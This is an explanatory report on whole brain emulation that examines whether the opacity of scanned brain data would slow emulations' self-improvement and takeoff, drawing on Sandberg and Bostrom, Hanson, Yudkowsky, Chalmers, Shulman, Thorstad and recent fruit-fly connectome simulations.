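# Would the opacity of emulated brains slow their self-improvement?

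## What is an emulated brain, and which part of it would nobody understand?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a computer model of every part, and run the model, which should think and behave much as the person did. The result is also called an "upload" or, in the economist Robin Hanson's writing, an "em". Nobody has emulated a human being.

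If copying a brain works at all, it would work without anyone knowing how the brain produces thought. Some writers infer from this that emulations would be hard to improve beyond the human level, and that machine intelligence reached this way would grow slowly. Others reply that emulations could be improved by trial and error on copies, or could study themselves. Judging between these views requires knowing what the copying involves.

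### From tissue to running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use its definitions. It describes a five-step procedure for emulating a brain.

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, then cut it into pieces or very thin slices. This destroys the brain, so with present methods it happens after death.
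2. Microscopes image every slice. The workshop's consensus was that the images must resolve details of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are some 50 nanometres across.
3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. People then correct the errors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the checking at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though he reports that new tracing software cuts the human share about eightyfold.
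4. Each cell gets a model according to its type. In the simplest kind, a neuron adds up incoming current, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. Richer models follow the ion channels in the cell's membrane.
5. A computer runs all the models together, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a newly started emulation may need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

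They take the word "emulation" from computing and define it against "simulation". Describe any system by a state $x(t)$, which changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, and by an output $O$ that depends on the state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model simulates the system if its outputs match the system's within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if its own update rule is also $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would contain the memory's trace or report that there is none.

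For a brain, $f$ is an enormous rule made of small ones, which determine what each neuron does next from its current state and the signals that reach it. A computer can therefore apply $f$ by updating the neurons moment by moment, without anyone having to describe what $f$ accomplishes as a whole.

### How much the engineers have to understand

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the local rules by which its parts change, would be enough to emulate it. They think it entirely possible that researchers could know all the parts and interactions and still not understand how these produce intelligence.

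In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains if scientists cannot explain them. Hanson answered that engineers need to know how each type of cell processes signals, and that "we don't need to understand why that works at higher levels of organization". The only other requirements he lists are cheap computers and scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution. He also pointed out that explanation comes in degrees, and that people have already built working replacements for body parts they only partly understand.

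Builders can make up for not understanding a brain by modeling it in finer detail, but this takes far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom rank eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. A model built from functional modules might run on modest hardware, but its builders would have to know what each module does, which would be most of a theory of thought. They estimate that running a human brain in real time would take 10^18 arithmetic operations per second if simple spiking neurons suffice, 10^22 if the model must track voltages and ion channels along each cell's branches, and 10^25 if it must also track the chemistry inside. The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that the necessary detail lies somewhere in that range, which spans a factor of ten million in computing power.

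Emulation still requires some functional understanding. Researchers must know which features of the tissue matter before they can decide what to scan for, and they need some grasp of higher-level function to tell whether a running model is behaving properly. Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail a simple summary of the finer processes can replace them. They concede that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

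### The emulator program and the brain data

An emulation has two components, and the argument over self-improvement depends on distinguishing them. The emulator program is the code that simulates neurons and synapses in general. It includes the equations for each cell type, the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and the code that spreads the work over many processors. Engineers write this program, and they can read, debug and rewrite it. The brain data, which nobody writes, comes from scanning one person's brain and records which neuron connects to which, how strongly, and with what cell properties.

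Emulating a brain would be much like emulating an old games console. Hobbyists have written programs that make a modern computer behave like a console from the 1980s. Suppose the studio behind a game has closed and lost the source code, so that only the bytes on the cartridge survive. The emulator's author knows what each instruction does on the console's processor, but she has never looked inside this game. Her program carries out the game's instructions one by one, and the game plays exactly as it used to, including its computer opponent. Possibly nobody alive could explain how that opponent chooses its moves.

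Hanson uses the same comparison, but it makes brains seem a little easier to understand than they are. Programmers wrote every routine in the game for a purpose, which a patient person could probably work out from the bytes. Evolution and a lifetime of experience produced the brain data, and Hanson calls evolution's contribution "spaghetti code". The console's processor also came with a manual, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the rules that cells follow.

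Schons gives the human brain about 86 billion neurons and implies some 3,000 to 6,000 synapses for each, or between 2.6 × 10^14 and 5.2 × 10^14 in total. Sandberg and Bostrom use a rounder figure of 10^15 synapses, and 8,000 terabytes to store them. Someone who read one synapse per second without sleeping would need about eight million years to finish the lower of Schons's totals. The data would be opaque because nobody can tell what a single entry, such as the strength of a connection between two particular cells, means by itself. An even longer list could be clear if each entry made sense on its own. Whatever a synapse contributes to a memory or a skill, it contributes together with a vast number of others.

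The division between the cell models and the wiring may be less clear than this. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain soon, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn from small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then infer how cells in larger brains behave. If a machine-learning system makes those inferences, some of the numbers in the cell models will be as unexplained as the wiring, though people could still understand the equations that use them.

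### More copies, higher speed, better thinking

The owner of the lost game can copy it onto a thousand computers, or run it at ten times its original speed, without understanding any of its code. Making the game's opponent play better is harder without that understanding.

An emulation could surpass a human being in the same ways. Once one good engineer's brain has been scanned, another copy of her needs more hardware but not another scan, so a firm could run thousands. Faster hardware would also let each copy think faster. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year (a year as the emulation experiences it) takes under nine hours. Finally, a quality gain would let an emulation think better at a given speed, for example by holding more in mind at once or by finding ideas that the original person would never have reached in any amount of time.

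Engineers can copy an emulation or speed it up without understanding how thought works, because they can do both by working on the hardware and the emulator program. Opacity matters when they try to improve the quality of its thinking. A system is opaque if people can copy and run it but nobody can say how its parts produce its abilities. According to the opacity argument, emulations would be hard to improve beyond human level because they are opaque, so gains in intelligence would come slowly. The argument is about the quality of thinking, so a thousand fast copies of a brilliant physicist would not be a counterexample, however much physics they did.

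This report asks whether opacity would slow takeoff, the passage from human-level to far superhuman machine intelligence. The length of a takeoff is measured from when a human-level machine first exists. Someone can therefore believe that emulation is a century away but its takeoff would take only a month, or that emulation is near but its takeoff would be slow.

### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a few small nervous systems and run simplified models on some of those maps, but they have not faithfully emulated any animal. Schons thinks any serious candidate must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He finds no existing model that has all of these. The table draws on his essay and on Zanichelli and colleagues, whose mouse figures date from 2025.

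| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Run as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | Models with a simulated body that reproduce basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | At least 70,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Whole-brain model of feeding and grooming responses |
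| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | All neurons, highly simplified, with guessed wiring |

The fly model shows how much a map leaves out. A group at Berkeley published it in 2024, using the map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, the modellers took only the connections and the number of contacts in each from the map. They took the chemical type of each synapse from another model's predictions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity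 spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others. Schons notes that the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that the model does not fly, learn or socialise.

Publicity has since overstated such progress. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced a fly brain emulation in a virtual body. Eon had based the brain on the Berkeley model and had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In September *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google had helped the research institute HHMI Janelia make. The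 map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days people were showing videos of the fly brain "playing" computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the one in his title had learned a single music track and made little use of its visual input.

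In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons describes the simulation as basic. The team gave each neuron 600 synapses on average and inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed, so the first emulations might well think more slowly than people. Memory and communication between processors limited the simulation more than arithmetic did.

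Hardware is hardly a constraint for emulating small animals. A chip from the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But modellers lack the data to set the parameters in the cell models. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons for a few minutes.

Projected dates vary with what people think an emulation must contain. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of voltages and ion channels are enough. They projected that a million-dollar computer could run such a model by 2033 on one hardware trend and by 2068 on another. Including the cell's chemistry moved those dates to 2044 and 2087. Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it would emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very optimistic compared with the other forecasts. The Allen Institute's *How far are we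 from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

Schons gives the most specific forecast. He expects a validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years and, if that succeeds, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. At today's prices, the human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars, so his forecast assumes that costs will keep falling. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects that the first emulations would probably combine data from many brains rather than copy a particular person. Combining data would not make their wiring any easier to understand.

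## Why would that make emulations hard to improve?

Suppose a company owns a working emulation of a good engineer and wants her to think better. Its staff would have to change the brain data, but they wouldn't know which of several hundred trillion connection strengths to change, or in which direction.

The opacity argument generalises from that company's problem:

1. Engineers can copy a brain into software without understanding how it produces thought.
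2. To raise the quality of an emulation's thinking, they would need that understanding.
3. Understanding of the brain comes slowly.
4. So the quality of emulations' thinking would improve slowly.

Few people dispute premise 1, though the more neuroscience a project has to do before it succeeds, the less opaque its emulation will be. Most objections are to premise 2. Some people think emulations could be improved by trial and error on copies, and others think a simple change, such as adding neurons, would make a brain cleverer. Artificial neural networks also count against premise 2, because engineers have made them much better without being able to explain them. Optimists reply to premise 3 that emulations could study their own brains far faster than neuroscientists have studied ours. Objections about consent and the law don't challenge the premises, but they affect whether anyone could carry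 out the trials.

Another reply is that even if this argument is correct, takeoff would not be slow, because emulations need not improve themselves if they can design an AI that is better than they are.

### Three people who expected difficulty

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their online debate from late 2008 about how fast machine intelligence could improve itself. In one post, Hanson described firms racing to build emulations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected designed AI to improve itself very quickly, replied that emulations should be grouped with modified humans rather than with AI. He listed the "difficulty of modifying the brainware without superhuman intelligence" among the drawbacks of modified humans.

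Yudkowsky also said that, while first reading the post, he had meant to object that emulations were "nonrecursive". Improvement is recursive when its results make the improver better at improving. An emulated neuroscientist who discovers something about brains does not become smarter unless somebody can use the discovery to change her own brain. In the same comment, he then raised a different objection, that anyone able to make emulations a thousand times cheaper to run could also upgrade them.

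Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark about brainware means that emulations would have to be superhuman before they could make themselves superhuman. They would be stuck only if they had no other route to superhuman intelligence, and if great speed and numbers could not make up for its absence. Yudkowsky made the remark as one item in a list and did not argue for either condition there.

Hanson also expected emulations to be hard to improve, but because of diminishing returns, which would apply to a transparent system too. He wrote that once emulations were common, people would explore many ways of expanding and reorganising minds, and would find the easy gains first. From his own experience of AI research, he expected the remaining problems to be "very hard to crack", though he added that such a wealthy society might solve them.

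It also fits Hanson's general view of innovation, which is that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ideas. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better ones, but by Hanson's account they did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson still expected an emulation economy to grow much faster than today's, because it could copy its workers and speed them up.

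Of the speakers, Salamon came closest to premise 2, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about her work with Carl Shulman. She said that an emulation is probably not designed for modular self-improvement. Gesturing at her head, she compared what was inside to "spaghetti code", programmers' term for code so tangled that nobody can follow one part without following the rest. She immediately added that people could try variations anyway.

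### Why tangled systems resist change

Engineers usually build software from modules, sections that exchange information only in agreed ways. So a programmer who rewrites the emulator's equation for one type of ion channel can be fairly sure she has not affected the code that divides work among the processors.

Dividing a system into modules makes changes easier to check. In a system of 1,000 parts where any part may affect any other, 499,500 pairs might interact. Suppose the parts are grouped into 100 modules of ten, and modules affect each other only as wholes. Each module has 45 internal pairs, which makes 4,500, and there are 4,950 pairs of modules, for a total of 9,450. Without modules, there are more than fifty times as many possible side effects to check. Programmers also leave notes about what each part is for, so later programmers don't have to find out by experiment.

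Brains are tangled in a further way, because the same connections probably serve many memories and skills at once. The Hopfield network, a textbook model of memory, makes this easy to see. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs across the whole network. To store $P$ memories, a programmer gives the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ the strength

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

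where $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the state of neuron $i$ in memory $\mu$. Every memory in which the two neurons agree adds 1 to the strength, and every memory in which they differ subtracts 1.

Suppose a network stores three memories, A, B and C, and two of its neurons agree in A and B but differ in C. The connection between them has strength 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An engineer who finds that 1 cannot tell whether it comes from a single memory or from 501 memories in which the neurons agree and 500 in which they differ. If she strengthens C by counting it twice, the connection's strength drops to 0, and it no longer supports A and B.

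The programmer who stored the memories could work out such side effects in advance, because she has the list of patterns. Someone with only the final connection strengths, which is roughly what a brain scan provides, cannot do this directly. Real synapses follow more complicated rules, but a change to improve one skill would probably also affect others that depend on the same synapses.

Brains have some division of labour. Bostrom mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but perform normally in most other respects, so some of the circuitry for music must be fairly separate from the rest. Careful changes may be safer than the comparison with spaghetti suggests. But an engineer could know which region handles music without knowing how to improve it.

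### A better emulation is not a better mind

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with opacity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asks whether a method that produces AI (machine intelligence of at least human level) will also lead to "AI+" (a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human). He argues that it will if the method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. For example, a programmer can improve a program, and a researcher who has trained an AI can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

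Chalmers gives sex as an example of a method that is not obviously extendible. It regularly produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it would not produce more intelligent babies. His other example is brain emulation. Better technology helps at first, since a crude emulation may be confused or impaired. Beyond a certain point, more accurate emulation only makes the copy more like the original person, not more intelligent than her. Chalmers first says that emulation alone is "not clearly a path to AI+", but by the end of the paragraph he says more firmly that some other path will have to supplement it.

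Emulations would be hard to improve even if neuroscientists understood the brain completely. A perfectly accurate emulation would only be as smart as the person who was scanned, so further work on scanning and simulation would eventually stop producing smarter emulations. People would then have to alter brains instead of copying them, and opacity would make that difficult.

Chalmers counts machine learning among the extendible methods, although learned systems are opaque too. Researchers can improve such systems because they control the process that produces them. A human brain is produced by evolution, then growth and upbringing, and a scan records only the result. So the opacity argument depends both on the brain data being unreadable and on engineers having no equivalent of a training process that they can adjust and run again.

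Chalmers also mentions the objection to his own view that humans may be at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. This problem is separate from opacity, because at a true local maximum every small change makes things worse, and even a complete theory of the brain would not reveal one that helps. He finds the idea not very plausible, though evolution's long search gives it some support.

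Chalmers's paper is weak evidence for a slow takeoff. He thinks emulation would probably help greatly in finding an extendible method, because emulated researchers could work faster or in large groups, people could modify emulated brains, and simulations would improve our understanding of cognition. When he says AI+ would come "soon after" AI, he means within decades, which is consistent with a takeoff of two years or thirty.

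### Effort matters as well as difficulty

How fast emulations improve depends on how hard they are to improve and on how much work goes into improving them. Bostrom combines the two in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who ran an online reading group on the book, sets out the relation in *Superintelligence 6*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

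Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom calls the relation between these quantities and the rate of improvement only qualitative until somebody says how to measure them, and Grace labels it true by definition. The relation cannot predict anything by itself, but it shows which quantity an argument is about.

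Opacity is a reason to expect high recalcitrance, but emulations could still improve quickly because they could supply an enormous amount of research effort. To take invented numbers, suppose opacity makes emulations a hundred times harder to improve than a designed AI of the same ability, but emulated researchers multiply the research effort by a thousand. Emulations would then improve ten times as fast as the designed AI would have with the original staff. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion therefore needs an extra assumption, either that effort will not grow faster than the difficulty or that additional researchers will soon be of little use.

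Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, challenged Hanson on this point. He asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson's experience of AI research really gave him reason to believe that he could not then build a superhuman AI within a month.

The studying would require a speed-up of about 110,000, and the month of work would amount to about 83 million researcher-years. That work would take as much computing power as a billion emulations running at human speed, or 10^27 operations per second even on the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. Shulman's challenge is therefore strongest if hardware is very abundant. It is not an objection to premise 2, since in his scenario the copies build a new AI by hand instead of improving themselves.

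### Before and after the first human emulation

Bostrom finds it hard to estimate the recalcitrance, or difficulty of making progress, on the way to the first human emulation. He thinks emulating an insect would show much more clearly how much work remains, and emulating a mouse would show it more clearly still. The early work needs advanced scanning and image interpretation, and possibly hundreds of machines working in parallel.

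Once a human emulation exists, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall sharply, because improving the emulation is mainly a software problem. Programmers could simplify the neuron models, speed up the code, and try adding neurons to various areas of the cortex. The company could scan people with different or greater talents, and managers could find new ways to organise workers whom they can copy and reset. Eventually the easy gains would run out and recalcitrance would rise again. Laws restricting emulation work might raise it further, though Bostrom thinks competition could also lead to their removal.

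Most of the gains Bostrom lists would not improve the quality of thought, so they do not contradict the opacity argument. Simpler neuron models and faster code reduce the computing power needed to run an emulation. Better management makes the same minds more productive. Scanning more talented people does improve the available emulations, but only up to the level of the best humans. Bostrom is more cautious about the remaining option, experiments on the emulated brain itself. He says that enhancing an emulation *could* turn out to be much easier than perfecting the imaging. He considers more fundamental reorganisation to be AI research rather than emulation.

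A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* doubted even the cautious comparison. People have already broken the task of building an emulation into many smaller problems, so its difficulties are familiar and look large. Nobody has done the same for enhancing one, and it may seem easier for that reason alone. This is a fair point, since Bostrom doesn't estimate how much work an improvement in quality would take.

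### Would an emulation takeoff be slower at all?

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He considers a slow takeoff improbable for machine intelligence in general. Grace found his argument for this unconvincing, mainly because he did not show that a project's own contribution to its progress would grow large enough to drive an intelligence explosion.

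Later in the book he considers a slower takeoff as one of three supposed advantages of reaching machine intelligence through emulation. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he is not sure why emulation would be slower, but he suggests two possible reasons. Emulations might use computers inefficiently, which would leave less of a hardware overhang (spare computing power on which a new kind of mind could multiply as soon as it appeared). Or they might be faster and more numerous than humans but not much better in quality.

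The suggestion about quality is close to the opacity argument's conclusion, but he raises it only as a possibility. The suggestion about hardware doesn't depend on opacity, and it could matter a great deal. Computers that could run ten million copies at the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range of computing estimates could run only one at the top.

He is also unsure that a slower takeoff would be an advantage. It might give people more time to keep control, but it would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which he considers a bad outcome.

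Grace is unsure that the transition would be slower with emulation than with AI, as that discussion assumes, and gives a reason it might be faster. In *Discontinuous paths*, she argues that technologies nearly always improve fairly smoothly, but that with emulation people would in effect be "stealing" a finished technology. She compares this to trying to steal nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would yield none of it for years, and then suddenly a great deal. She adds that people also expect designed AI to arrive with a jump, though for quite different reasons, and wonders whether she is overstating how smooth progress usually is.

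Grace's reason for expecting a jump relies on the same fact as premise 1, that people can copy a brain without understanding it. Human-level ability could therefore arrive abruptly, but the quality of thinking could then stay at that level for a long time because nobody would understand the brain well enough to improve it. Both arguments could be right, since Grace's is about reaching the human level and the opacity argument is about going beyond it.

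If the first emulation arrived abruptly when plenty of hardware was available, it would still affect the takeoff, since thousands of copies could follow almost at once. But the first emulation may run too slowly to have that effect. At the speed of the Fudan University simulation, an emulated engineer would take 120 years to do one year's work.

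## Could emulations be made far cheaper to run without being understood?

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the first working emulation to be very expensive. He wrote that a project would use as much fidelity as it could afford until it had an emulation that people could talk to. To make it cheaper, its engineers would then immediately "try multitudes of ways to cut corners", checking that the emulation "stayed sane". He thought they would easily find savings of several orders of magnitude, mostly from many small improvements, but that further savings would quickly become hard to find.

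Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations far cheaper without understanding them. Compared with emulating a whole bird, he replied, making the emulated bird run several orders of magnitude more efficiently without understanding how it works "seems like a much, much stronger claim." He therefore objected that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could also upgrade them. If he is right, people who think emulations are too opaque to upgrade should also expect them to stay expensive.

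Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably simulate the brain in needless detail. He cited Sandberg and Bostrom, who say that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones because nobody will yet know from experience which details matter. Two participants in their workshop suggested that the first emulations might have to track protein complexes inside each cell, while most of a mature emulation could run on models of voltages or simple spikes.

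If the first emulation included the cell's chemistry and simple spiking neurons turned out to be enough, dropping the chemistry would cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten million, on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. Engineers could do this without finding out what any connection in the brain data was for.

Researchers could simplify an emulation one cell type at a time. They would feed the detailed model of a neuron thousands of input patterns, record when it fired, and fit a simpler model to those records. Then they would use the simpler model for every neuron of that type and compare the new emulation with the original. They would need to know the cells well, but they wouldn't need a theory of how thought works.

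Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger if the first emulation already uses the simplest neuron models that work. Better code would still help, but to cut the computation by another factor of a thousand, engineers might have to replace whole circuits, for example by swapping the wiring of the visual cortex for a compact program that recognises objects. Someone who understood the visual cortex well enough to write that program could probably write a better one too. So the objection applies to savings from changing the brain data, while Hanson's reply applies to savings from improving the emulator program. Nobody knows how large the savings from improving the program could be. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the necessary level of detail is unknown.

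### Cheaper fruit flies

Engineers have made simulations of the fruit fly's brain run much faster without working out what its circuits do. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved the Berkeley fly model onto twelve Intel chips designed for spiking neurons. They replaced exact numbers with rounded ones, stored each connection strength in nine bits, and in one version updated the neurons every millisecond instead of every tenth of a millisecond. The simulation ran about 3 to 350 times faster than the reference program, with the largest gains when few neurons were active.

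To check it, the team switched on the sugar-sensing neurons and compared each neuron's average firing rate with its rate in the reference program. Some neurons fired too often and others too rarely. The team then added its approximations to an ordinary simulation one at a time. Capping the strongest 0.007 per cent of connections reproduced the excess firing, and changing how the sensory neurons were stimulated reproduced the shortfall. The team could therefore find the cause of both errors without having to explain how the circuit works.

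One of the best ways Wang and colleagues saved memory in their fly simulation would not work for an emulated person, who would need to learn. Some fly neurons receive more than 10,000 connections, too many for the memory on each part of the chip. The researchers let connections of equal strength onto the same neuron share one entry, which reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron to 165. But connections can share an entry only if their strengths never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn.

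*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran a model based on the larger map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in real time on a single low-cost chip. When a neuron fires, a simple program queues a separate reminder for each of its connections (up to 11,200) to deliver the signal 1.8 milliseconds later. Since all connections in the model have the same delay, Ye's design stores one reminder for the whole neuron and looks up its connections when the signal is due. This cut the queue's peak size by about 96 per cent, and the results on six test inputs were identical to the last bit.

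Ye also compressed the stored state of each neuron from 41 bits to 24. Only about 42 per cent of spikes then matched the uncompressed model exactly, but the overall pattern of firing stayed very close. Ye had fed images of handwritten digits into the fly's visual neurons and trained a classifier to read the digits from the activity of other neurons. With the compressed model, the classifier gave the same answer as before on all 10,000 test images.

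Whether a 42 per cent match is good enough depends on how much brains vary anyway. Stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small errors sometimes matter. But brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy will follow the original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, which researchers could test by measurement alone.

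A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 62.6 per cent of the spikes and changed 987 of the 10,000 answers. Yet its accuracy on the digits was 87.82 per cent, slightly higher than the uncompressed model's 86.91, because Ye had tuned the format for accuracy. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the damaged model was a small improvement. Hanson's engineers could make the same mistake if they tested an emulation's sanity only by talking to it or giving it work. They would also need to compare its internal activity with that of the detailed original, which they would have.

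The fly results only partly support Hanson. Both models used simple neurons from the start, so there was no chemistry to remove, and much of the gain came from specialised hardware. The tests were also too short to reveal slow failures. The comparison of Ye's formats covered at most 20 seconds of simulated time. A person's emulation, for example, might converse normally for an hour but forget everything new within a month.

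### Shulman's loop

Each reduction in cost could speed up the next, because emulations can do research on cheaper emulations. Shulman modelled this in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that once running an emulated engineer costs less than paying a human one, the project no longer has to search for experts, and its progress is limited only by the number of computers it can get.

His model has three quantities. The stock of research, $s$, is the total number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulations. The hardware, $h$, is the number of units of computing the project has. The efficiency, $e$, is how many emulated researchers can run on one unit. At any moment $h$ times $e$ researchers are at work, so research accumulates at the rate

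$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

Efficiency depends on $s$ because past research has made emulations cheaper to run. Shulman, who described this in words rather than equations, treats $h$ as fixed in the short run.

To get numbers out of the model, suppose efficiency grows as a power of the research stock:

$$e(s) = e_0\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{b}$$

Here $s_0$ and $e_0$ are the starting values, and $b$ measures how strongly research reduces the computation each emulation needs. If $b = 1$, doubling the research stock doubles the number of emulations a computer can run. If $b = 0.5$, doubling the stock multiplies that number by only about 1.4, and if $b = 2$, by four.

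Suppose a project has put in 10,000 researcher-years by the time its emulations can take over the work. At constant efficiency, 1,000 researchers would double that total in ten years, and a million would double it in under four days. Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware for many millions of copies from its country's server farms. The table starts with a million emulated researchers and keeps the hardware fixed.

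| $b$ | First doubling of research | Each later doubling takes | Emulations a thousand times cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no savings) | 3.7 days | Twice as long as the last | Never |
| 0.5 | 3.0 days | 1.4 times as long as the last | 20 years |
| 1 | 2.5 days | The same time | 25 days |
| 2 | 1.8 days | Half as long as the last | 3.5 days |

With $b = 0.5$, emulations become ten times cheaper in about two months and a hundred times cheaper in two years, but making them another ten times cheaper takes eighteen more years. With $b = 2$, the equation gives an infinite number of researchers after 3.65 days. A project that starts with a thousand researchers instead of a million follows the same curves a thousand times more slowly.

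Shulman claimed that with ten times the hardware needed for steady growth, software would improve in "an immediate explosion". If efficiency follows a power law, he is partly wrong. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, but whether growth accelerates depends on $b$, so growth that was slowing down will still slow down. He is right that a project with enough hardware could make large gains quickly even while its progress was slowing.

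No real project could follow the $b = 2$ curve to its end, because an infinite number of researchers on a fixed set of computers would each have to run on no computing at all. If an emulation needs at least simple spiking neurons, then even one that started with the cell's full chemistry could reduce its computing needs by a factor of only ten million. Testing would slow the project well before that. A million researchers cannot shorten a check that has to cover a subjective month, and at human speed one such check would last longer than the whole 3.65 days. Running the test copy a thousand times faster would cut the check to about 45 minutes, but it would take a thousand times the hardware, and researchers would still have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous model from 1960 in which world population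 became infinite by 2026, whereas the actual growth rate fell.

Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". Even if an emulated engineer is cheap to run, a company that assigns her to research gives up what a customer would have paid for her time. Hanson is right about this, but the cost seems affordable. If her time would sell for \$100,000 a year, the first 10,000 researcher-years would cost a billion dollars in lost sales. Hanson himself thought the exclusive right to make emulations at a cost below most human wages would be worth many trillions.

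Shulman replied that the company with the only affordable design would get far more research for its money than its rivals. James Miller, an economist who also took part, argued that a rival with good prospects could raise whatever money it needed. They disagreed about whether one company would pull ahead, but emulations could become cheaper either way.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume growth that research rarely sustains. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help, because "fishing-out is a feature of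 problems, not agents". He accepts that the first improvements to emulations might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

He is surely right that savings would get harder to find, but Shulman's loop can still accelerate. When $b = 2$, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but the project has twice as many researchers by then, so each doubling takes less time. Growth slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, which happens when $b$ is below 1.

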